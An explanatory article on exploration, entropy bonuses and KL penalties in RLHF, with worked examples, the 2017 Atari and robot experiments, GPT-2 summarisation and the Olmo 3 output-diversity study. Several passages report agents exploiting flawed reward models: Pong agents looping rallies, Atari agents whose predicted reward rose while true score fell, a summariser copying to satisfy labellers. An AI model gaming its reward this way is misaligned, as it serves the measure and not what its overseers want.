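# Exploration and Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

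## How a model learns from feedback and how it stops trying alternatives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. It suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama models and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the other systems trained with it.

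During training, the model produces responses that are already fairly probable, people judge them, and the update makes the preferred ones more probable. A better response that the model almost never produces may not come up at all, so people can't judge it. Training can then end in *premature convergence*, in which the model settles on one way of behaving before better ones have been tried often enough for anyone to recognise them. The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means trying responses of uncertain value to learn about them, although some will turn out to be bad.

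### From comparisons to a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible response a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Before RLHF, developers train the model on a large body of text and usually on examples of good answers, so it starts out much more likely to give some responses than others.

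*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a procedure still recognisable in current systems. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post and asked hired labellers which of two was better. They then trained a *reward model* to predict these choices by giving each summary a score. Finally, they adjusted the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to earn higher scores. They could then collect new comparisons using the updated policy and repeat the process. The published data contain 64,832 comparisons. Some of the summaries came from the initial policy, baseline systems and the people who wrote the posts, so labellers saw a wider range of summaries than the current policy alone would have produced.

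The scores have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. Only differences between scores matter.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula. The assistant can hedge by listing a few possible causes and suggesting a look at the documentation, or it can attempt the repair by writing a new formula, which may be wrong. The reward model scores the hedged reply 0.6 and the direct attempt 0.8, and the starting model hedges 95% of the time. By the preference formula above, a gap of 0.2 means that people prefer the attempt in about 55 of 100 comparisons. This preference is so weak that it takes roughly 400 comparisons to place it two standard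 errors above 50%.

In the policy update, the policy produces responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each one as a whole. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average on that prompt and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The difference between a response's score and the average is its *advantage*. Lambert describes how many current algorithms draw several responses to the same prompt and use the group's average score as the baseline. A response that is not sampled has no measured advantage and gets no direct update.

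*Offline* RLHF uses comparisons collected before the policy starts to change, while *online* RLHF gathers new comparisons on the policy's own responses as it changes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes offline RLHF as inherently unable to explore adaptively and says that this wastes expensive feedback.

*Over-optimisation* begins when real quality starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. It happens because the score only estimates what people want, and a policy that moves far from the responses people have compared will produce some that the reward model overrates.

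### The entropy bonus and the KL penalty

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible responses. A policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. With two replies the maximum is 0.69, at an even split (using natural logarithms), and the starting model in the example, at 95 to 5, has 0.20. For language models, researchers usually compute entropy over the next token and average it along the response.

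An *entropy bonus* adds α·H to the training objective, so that the policy maximises its average reward plus a payment for variety. The coefficient α sets the size of the payment. The best possible policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

exp(r/α).

With α = 0.1, the gap of 0.2 between the two replies makes the attempt e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the hedge, so the optimal policy hedges 12% of the time, however often the starting model hedged.

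A *KL penalty* works from that habit. It subtracts β·KL from the objective, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is Σ π log(π/π_ref), π is the current policy and π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is zero when the two agree, and it is heaviest when the policy puts a lot of probability on something the reference model rarely does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. One differentiates the objective with respect to each probability, holds their total at one and sets the result to zero. This leaves log π equal to log π_ref + r/β plus a constant, so the best policy is proportional to

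π_ref · exp(r/β).

In the example, the reference odds are 1 attempt to 19 hedges. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies those odds by the same 7.4, to about 1 to 2.6. The optimal policy still hedges 72% of the time, even though the attempt is now known with certainty to score higher.

The two formulas are close relatives. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference model treats all responses alike, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, write the connection as an identity:

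−KL = H + Σ π log π_ref.

A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus and a second term that reduces the reward for each response, more so for responses that are rarer under the reference model. At β = 0.1, this term subtracts 0.30 from the reward for an attempt and 0.005 from the reward for a hedge. That leaves 0.50 for the attempt and 0.595 for the hedge, so the hedge scores higher. A policy that always attempted the repair would score 0.50 on the full objective, less than the 0.61 that the unchanged starting model scores.

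Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for their KL penalty. It "acts as an entropy bonus", which encourages exploration and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those that the reward model saw in training. In the example, the KL penalty does increase variety, raising entropy from 0.20 to 0.59, compared with 0.37 under the entropy bonus, but the responses still centre on what the model already tended to produce. Developers accept this for the second reason, since a penalty that holds back a good response also holds back strange ones that a reward model may overrate.

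Everything depends on the size of the coefficient.

| α or β | Share of hedges with an entropy bonus | Share of hedges with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 26% |
| 0.01 | almost none | almost none |

At the bottom of the table, both optima are nearly deterministic. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1 multiply the reference odds by e^1000. Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty never drives the probability of a response to zero if the reference model can produce it, and they conclude that the penalty rules out collapse. In practice this guarantees little, because at β = 0.01 the hedge in the example keeps a probability of about four in a hundred million, and no training run would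 ever sample it.

In language models, the entropy bonus spreads probability over individual texts rather than strategies, a problem that the example with two replies doesn't show. If hedging had ten equally good wordings for every wording of the attempt, the optimum at α = 0.1 would hedge 58% of the time instead of 12%. Most strings of tokens are also gibberish, so an even spread over all of them is a poor target. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral AI's reasoning model, found the bonus unstable. On a dataset of mathematics problems, entropy fell despite the bonus, while on a mixture of mathematics and code, the same coefficient raised entropy far too much. Mistral's team also looked at a KL penalty and found it mostly a hindrance, because they expected their model to move far from its starting point.

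### Why a better reply can stay rare

Both optima describe where training would end if the policy could sample every response as often as needed. Real training uses a handful of samples per prompt. If the model hedges 95% of the time, the probability that eight samples contain no attempt is 0.95^8, or about 66%. When that happens, all eight replies earn the average reward of 0.6, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt requires 59 samples.

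Unlimited sampling would not remove the problem. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the expected update for a softmax policy, one that turns a raw number for each response into a probability. The push on a response's raw number is

p(r − average r),

its probability times its advantage. When the attempt has a probability of 0.05, the average reward is 0.61 and the push is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. At a probability of 0.5 the average has risen to 0.70, which cuts the advantage to 0.10, and yet the push is 0.05, five times as strong. Rare behaviour therefore improves its position slowly even when it is better. If one follows the equation through time, nearly half of the journey from 5% to 50% goes on getting from 5% to 10%. A start from 1% makes the whole journey more than four times as long.

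With only two replies, the expected push always favours the better one, but a third reply can change that. Suppose that the starting model hedges 90% of the time, makes a good attempt 5% of the time and botches the repair in the remaining 5%, for a reward of 0. The average reward is now 0.58. The push on the hedge is 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 and the push on the good attempt is 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011, so the best of the three replies becomes less likely relative to the hedge until botched repairs have become rarer. Sinha and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer loop. They argue that maximising average reward itself leads to collapse onto a few responses, and that exploration only delays it. However, their derivation covers an objective without an entropy or KL term. With either term, the optimum keeps some probability on both the hedge and the good attempt, as the formulas above show.

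Errors in the reward model can worsen premature convergence. Suppose people have compared only a few attempts, which happened to be poor, so the reward model scores an attempt at 0.5 when its true value is 0.8. Under a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy then makes an attempt 1.9% of the time. A new round of 1,000 responses would contain about 19 attempts for people to judge, compared with 280 under the correct score. Offline training has no new round, so the error remains. An entropy bonus of 0.1 would keep attempts at 27% despite the bad score, which leaves plenty of evidence to correct it. But the bonus has the same effect when the score is right. If the true value of an attempt is 0.5, the policy still makes one 27% of the time for as long as the bonus lasts.

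Training can plateau without having converged prematurely. Jia and colleagues distinguish natural convergence, where the model has learned what it can from the data, from premature convergence, which the algorithm causes and a different algorithm would have avoided by reaching a better solution. Researchers can tell the two apart only by finding that better solution. Many have used *entropy collapse*, a rapid fall of entropy towards zero, as the warning sign, because performance on reasoning tasks tends to level off at about the same time.

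Jia and colleagues tested whether raising entropy is enough to lift the plateau. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model three times on problems with automatically checked answers. One run used a standard algorithm throughout. The second added 0.01·H to the objective for the first 500 steps, and the third added a similar term to the reward. All three then continued for another 500 steps under the standard algorithm. Both additions raised entropy while they lasted, but neither run finished higher than the first. The experiment gives little evidence about a bonus that stays on for the whole of training, or about rewards that come from people, but it is evidence against treating entropy as the cause of the plateau. Entropy can be high because a policy produces many useless answers, or low because it is confident and right.

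A further comparison varied the reward gap divided by β, which is the exponent in the factor that multiplies the odds. Runs with a larger value levelled off sooner, but the run with the smallest value ended with lower accuracy, so slowing convergence does not guarantee a better result.

### Passive and directed exploration

*Passive exploration* relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes it as the general practice in standard online RLHF. The policy samples pairs of responses and people compare them, but the procedure doesn't favour new responses. If the best response has a low probability, passive exploration is unlikely to find it, and the policy stays near a local optimum, where its behaviour is better than similar alternatives but not the best possible. An entropy bonus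 increases the randomness, but exploration remains passive because the bonus doesn't depend on what people have already judged.

*Directed exploration* picks responses because their estimated rewards are uncertain. Its best-known principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means adding an *optimism bonus* to the estimated reward of little-tried responses so that the policy tries them. In the example, a bonus of 0.3 would lift the mistaken score of 0.5 to 0.8, and the KL-penalised policy would make an attempt 28% of the time instead of 1.9%. The bonus would shrink as judgements reduced the uncertainty. If an attempt proved to be worth 0.8, the estimated reward would rise to that level and the policy would keep making attempts without the bonus, but if it proved to be worth 0.5, attempts would become rare again. The main advantage over an entropy bonus is that an entropy bonus keeps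 rewarding variety after the uncertainty is resolved.

The main difficulty is knowing what the system is uncertain about. When there are only two possible replies, it can count how often it has tried each, but a language model rarely writes the same long response twice. Li and colleagues report that explicitly estimating uncertainty generally takes too much computation for large language models, and this has led researchers to look for substitutes that need less. A system can also explore by choosing which prompts to use. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes methods that select informative prompts from methods that encourage novel responses.

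### Who receives the trial responses

A policy can try out responses on a reward model, on paid annotators or on the product's users. A bad response does by far the least harm on the reward model, where it wastes only computation. But this kind of trial gives only a score, such as 0.8, and cannot reveal whether that score is wrong, because no person has judged the response.

Annotators can correct the score, but they have to be paid, and making their judgements reliable takes effort. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). A bad summary did little harm in this setting because the labeller just chose the other one.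 Annotators' preferences in a controlled task may still differ from what users want, which Lambert treats as a basic weakness of the method.

Feedback from live users closes some of the gap. It can be explicit, such as a click on a rating button, or implicit. Lambert's examples of implicit feedback are asking for the output again, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Many people give this feedback, unpaid, while using the model for a real purpose. But the person with the broken spreadsheet did not sign up to judge replies, usually sees one reply rather than two, and may paste a wrong formula into their accounts before anyone learns that it is wrong. If the attempt is truly worth 0.5 and the developer serves the policy with the entropy bonus of 0.1, 27 of every 100 users get the worse reply.

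## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: an entropy bonus for a changing reward

RLHF with deep neural networks goes back to June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare short video clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments on seven games and eight robot tasks, all with the true score hidden from the agent. The researchers added an entropy bonus to the robots' training because the reward kept changing as people gave more feedback. Their Pong experiments produced an early case of a *conservative strategy*, in which an agent avoids bad feedback by attempting less.

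### Learning a task from short clips

Each agent started by acting at random. The system cut the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed them in pairs to a contractor, who picked the better clip, called a tie or said they could not compare them. The reward model scored every moment of a clip and added up the scores. It learned at the same time as the policy, whose changing behaviour supplied new clips to compare.

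Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took an evaluator less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Failed attempts did little harm because nobody was relying on the robot.

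With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed, but in the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. An agent exploring at random in Enduro rarely overtakes other cars, which is the aim of the game. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn from attempts that earned no points.

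### Why a changing reward calls for more exploration

In most reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed, but here each new set of comparisons changed the reward model, so behaviour that earned a high reward early in training could earn a low one later. Christiano and colleagues kept the settings that worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only the entropy bonus for the robots.

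The simulated robots were trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits how far a single update can change the policy by keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a set value. Unlike a KL penalty, this limit has no fixed reference model, so many small updates can add up to a large change.

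TRPO explores passively, and OpenAI's educational page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* warns that the policy typically becomes less random as it exploits rewards it has already found, and can get trapped in a local optimum. Small updates slow this loss of randomness and leave time to try alternatives. Christiano and colleagues argued that this may not be enough when the reward is changing. By the time the reward model has improved, the policy may have stopped producing the behaviour that would now be rewarded.

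A simplified robot shows how an entropy bonus can help. Suppose that it has one joint, draws the force of each push from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and loses ½d² of reward when a push misses the best force by d. Once the curve is centred on the best force, the average loss is ½σ², so without a bonus the ideal σ is zero. The entropy of a bell curve is ln σ plus a constant, so with an entropy bonus of α the policy maximises

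α ln σ − ½σ².

The maximum is at σ = √α. A bonus of 0.01 therefore keeps σ at 0.1.

Suppose new comparisons move the best force by 1. Shifting the centre of the curve by d, with σ unchanged, gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). If TRPO limits the divergence to 0.01, each update can move the centre by at most 0.14σ. The policy then needs about 70 updates to reach the new best force if σ is 0.1, but about 700 if σ has shrunk to 0.01. A real policy can widen its curve again and so need fewer updates, but the entropy bonus prevents much of the narrowing.

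These are the settings that Christiano and colleagues used:

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | TRPO | Advantage actor-critic (A2C) |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for the swimming robot) | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of predicted rewards | 1 | 0.05 |
| Comparisons from the initial random policy | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Point at which the rate of new comparisons has halved | 2 million frames | 5 million frames |

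The entropy bonus for the Atari games was already standard. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) had found that it improved exploration "by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies", and they credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. Their rewards were fixed. Christiano and colleagues added a second reason to use the bonus, that the reward itself may later change.

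The effect of the entropy coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. Relative to the spread of predicted per-step rewards, a coefficient of 0.01 was 20 times as large in the Atari games as in the robot tasks, although the two algorithms differ too much for this to be an exact comparison of strength.

Christiano and colleagues gave a plausible argument for the entropy bonus but didn't test it separately. They ran several *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, but none removed the bonus. The closest thing to evidence is that robots trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, which was a surprise. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues list the bonus as one possible explanation, but they also suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from or differently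 scaled.

They took other precautions against settling too early. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the policy started learning, to reduce the chance that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. They also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that judgements of new behaviour would carry enough weight.

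### Choosing clips by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues used an *ensemble* of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. It would likely choose a pair if the three models put the chance of a person preferring the left clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, but not if all three put it at 50%, because they would then be rating the clips about equally good.

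This directed people's attention towards uncertain comparisons, but the policy received no reward for producing clips on which the models disagreed. The system could therefore choose only among clips of what the policy already did.

An ablation compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random. The researchers replaced people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Choosing by disagreement did not reliably help, and in some tasks it made the agents worse. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and wrote that a system would ideally pick comparisons by the expected value of the information they provide. Disagreement indicates that an answer is uncertain, but the answer may make no difference to what the agent should do.

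In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also found no benefit. The ensemble did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to picking clips at random. Later work with language models has revived the idea in other forms.

### How an agent learned not to lose at Pong

In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, while the policy was still acting at random. The reward model then stayed fixed as the policy changed. The resulting agents did poorly, and in Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They kept rallies going by repeating the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

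The early clips help explain this. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports an average point difference of −20.4 for random play, or about one point won for every 35 lost. Clips of such play contain many missed balls and hardly any winning shots. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but has little chance to learn that scoring is good.

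If the reward model for Pong gives −1 to clips in which the agent loses a point and 0 to all others, including those in which it scores, an agent that returns every ball earns the highest possible reward. Trying to win only adds a risk of missing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a further error. When feedback stops early, the reward model has to predict the value of situations nobody has judged, and its predictions can be too high. The policy in Pong had learned to keep rallies going endlessly rather than win or lose a point. If the reward model gave each clip of a rally even 0.1, ending the rally with a winning shot would reduce the agent's reward.

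This is premature convergence caused by missing feedback, and an entropy bonus would not fix it. The standard Atari settings already included a bonus of 0.01. More randomness might have produced more winning shots, but the reward model would have kept scoring them too low because nobody was judging the new behaviour.

Collecting feedback throughout training closes this gap. As the policy gets better at returning the ball, new clips show longer rallies and occasional winning shots. Comparisons between these clips train the reward model to rate scoring higher, which gives the policy an incentive to try it. With only 3,300 comparisons from the program, spread across training, the Pong agents in the main experiments matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. The agents in the ablation had about 5,000 comparisons, so the timing mattered more than the amount.

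Ibarz and colleagues found the same problem with reward models trained on far more than random play. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept being updated. The new agents learned behaviour that the frozen model rewarded too highly, and their predicted reward rose while their true score fell. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of this kind only when the reward model stopped receiving new feedback.

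Fresh feedback is still useful only if the policy produces behaviour worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that are hard to explore, the agent made no progress when it learned from comparisons alone. Annotators tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. Recordings of people playing the games worked better because they gave the policy a starting point from which it could reach rewards.

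### From random agents to language models

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reward models trained on comparisons to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An Atari agent can start by acting at random because it has at most 18 actions, and random button presses occasionally return a ball. This was impractical for GPT-2, which chooses among 50,257 tokens and would almost never produce a sentence by picking them at random. Ziegler and colleagues therefore started from the trained language model and used a KL penalty in place of an entropy bonus, although the penalty also favours outputs that were already likely under that model.

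The need for fresh feedback carried over only partly to language tasks. Ziegler and colleagues found that for continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons collected beforehand worked as well as 5,000 collected during training. They suggest that these style tasks needed little data anyway. For summaries, people preferred the model trained with fresh feedback on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

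Collecting feedback continuously also made the system hard to debug and the labels hard to check. Ziegler and colleagues recommended training the policy against a fixed reward model and then collecting a new batch of comparisons, so that the reward changes only between rounds. Researchers are still working on keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model each round and measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, much as TRPO limits each update relative to the current policy. This lets the policy move further from the starting model over successive rounds.

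In the summarisation experiments, the starting model affected how much the trained model copied. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences from the text it was summarising, and these were usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training reinforced copying because they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. When they started from a version of GPT-2 already trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%.

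Copying was a safe strategy, and labellers preferred the copying model to one that paraphrased more on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 11 and 20 for the other model. Ziegler and colleagues still regarded the result as a mismatch between what they wanted and what labellers rewarded, because checking for copied sentences is a quick way to judge accuracy.

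## Olmo 3: at which stage of training variety is lost

The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained had settled on copying. Later language models lose variety more broadly, with repeated answers to one prompt becoming more alike during training. Developers train a model in several stages, and researchers have blamed different stages for this loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared saved copies from every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In one of its training lines, nearly all the loss of variety came before any training on preferences.

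### The earlier finding about RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found a large loss of variety at the RLHF step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first by *supervised fine-tuning* (imitating example answers) and then by RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version of the model. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning, though a third measure, based on whether they contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

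The RLHF model still wrote better summaries, as judged by GPT-4, even of news articles, which it had not trained on. Kirk and colleagues also tried a heavier KL penalty, expecting it to keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Quality fell, as they had expected, but variety also fell, whereas the formula for the optimal policy predicts that it would rise.

Their comparison started from the supervised model, so it could not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed from the *base model*, which is trained only on a large body of text.

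### Three training lines from one base model

That measurement was possible with Olmo 3 because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter base model and 12 models of the same size trained from it along three training paths.

The Think line produces a model that reasons at length before answering. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and no KL penalty.

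The Instruct line, which answers directly, went through the same three stages with different data. Its supervised examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. None of the training signals Karouzos and colleagues describe was a human rating, so the study applies to RLHF only by analogy.

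They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and contested questions of value. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers, using four measures:

- *Semantic spread* is the average distance between answers after another model has turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Identical answers score 0.
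- The *Vendi score* converts the same distances into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16.
- *Lexical variety* counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length.
- *Logical variety* rises when answers contradict one another and falls when they imply one another.

### Where the variety went

The table gives the change in semantic spread at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's spread, averaged over the 15 tasks.

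| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole net loss of variety. The Instruct line fits the earlier finding better, because DPO removed more than a third of the variety left after supervised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues were therefore right that training on preferences can make a model's outputs less varied, but a study that starts from the supervised model can miss the larger part of the loss.

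The answers converged in meaning more than in wording. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while lexical variety held steady or rose. In story writing, the Think model's lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The RL-Zero figure of 93% is weak evidence in favour of reinforcement learning, because most of these models had changed little in any respect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception, a variant trained for longer on code, raised first-attempt success on the programming test HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, while its effective number of different answers stayed close to the base model's (2.7 compared with 2.5). The type of reward also seems to matter, since the model trained to follow instructions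 kept 99% of the base model's spread on average and the first code model kept 88%.

### How far the training data explain the loss

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their data. A model that imitates two teachers with similar training will learn a narrow range of answers, and the Think model narrowed on every task, including tasks unlike its training examples. The Instruct line's supervised stage began from the narrowed Think model, and training on more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports the general point, reporting that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards narrowing and can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its training data.

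The evidence that the data caused the loss of variety is still indirect, because nobody trained two models that differed only in their number of teachers. Besides having a different number of teachers, the Instruct data left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. The two lines also ended at nearly the same level of variety, so the data may affect when a model narrows more than how narrow it becomes. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little variety left to remove from a model that has already narrowed, because the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what the model usually writes.

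They tested one rival explanation, that writing out the reasoning forces the answers into a common form. They made the Think models answer without reasoning and concluded that this did not restore variety, but their figures are less clear-cut. On the three summarisation tasks, the spread of the final Think model's answers roughly doubled, although the summaries got much worse. In mathematics and code the spread stayed low or fell further, so the reasoning format can't explain the loss there.

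### When narrowing is harmless

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. If training removes the wrong ones, the spread falls and nobody has lost anything. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from true narrowing by measuring the spread again among correct answers only. These are the values for the base model and the final Instruct model:

| Task | Spread of all answers | Spread of correct answers | Second drop as a share of the first |
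|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable conditions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety came from removing errors, but the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so there were few correct answers to compare. On IFEval, nearly all of the loss was true narrowing. For MBPP, the study's text gives a share of only 38%, but its table doesn't support that figure.

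Even true narrowing may not matter to someone who wants one correct sum or one working program, but it does matter to a developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but the pattern also holds between models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, two models each got about 49% right on a single attempt. The one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. Voting made every model worse on the TruthfulQA test, where the usual answer is a popular misconception.

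Narrowing does the most harm in stories and contested questions, because they have no single right answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their spread. The study measures only how far answers differ, so it doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared. In story writing, both final models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons judged by a language model, but their effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A person who asks for one story gets a better one, but when many people ask, they get similar stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories while making them more similar.

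### Why the usual objective asks for a narrow policy

The Olmo 3 study shows where in training variety is lost, but it doesn't settle why training on rewards narrows a model's outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual objective often has a narrow policy as its solution, so even perfect training would produce one.

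Their argument starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Dividing its value for response A by its value for response B cancels the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms leaves

log [π(A)/π(B)] = log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

The first term is the reference model's preference between the two responses, and the second is the reward gap divided by β. If A scores 0.1 more than B and β is 0.01, the second term is 10, and training multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^10, or about 22,000. People might barely notice such a gap, since under the preference formula they would choose A in 52 or 53 of 100 comparisons. Yet the optimal policy would almost never produce B unless the reference model had strongly favoured it.

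If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's preference. Suppose two formulas would repair a spreadsheet equally well, but the reference model writes the familiar one 15 times as often as the unusual one. The optimal policy has the same ratio whatever the value of β, so developers cannot reduce this preference by lowering β.

When the better response is also the rarer one, the equation implies that the two are equally likely if β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds. In the earlier example of hedging and attempting, this value is 0.2/ln 19, or about 0.07, and the policy mostly hedges when β is higher.

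This account can't explain the biggest loss of variety in Olmo 3, which happens during supervised fine-tuning, where there is no reward. It applies more naturally to DPO, which aims at the same KL-penalised optimum.

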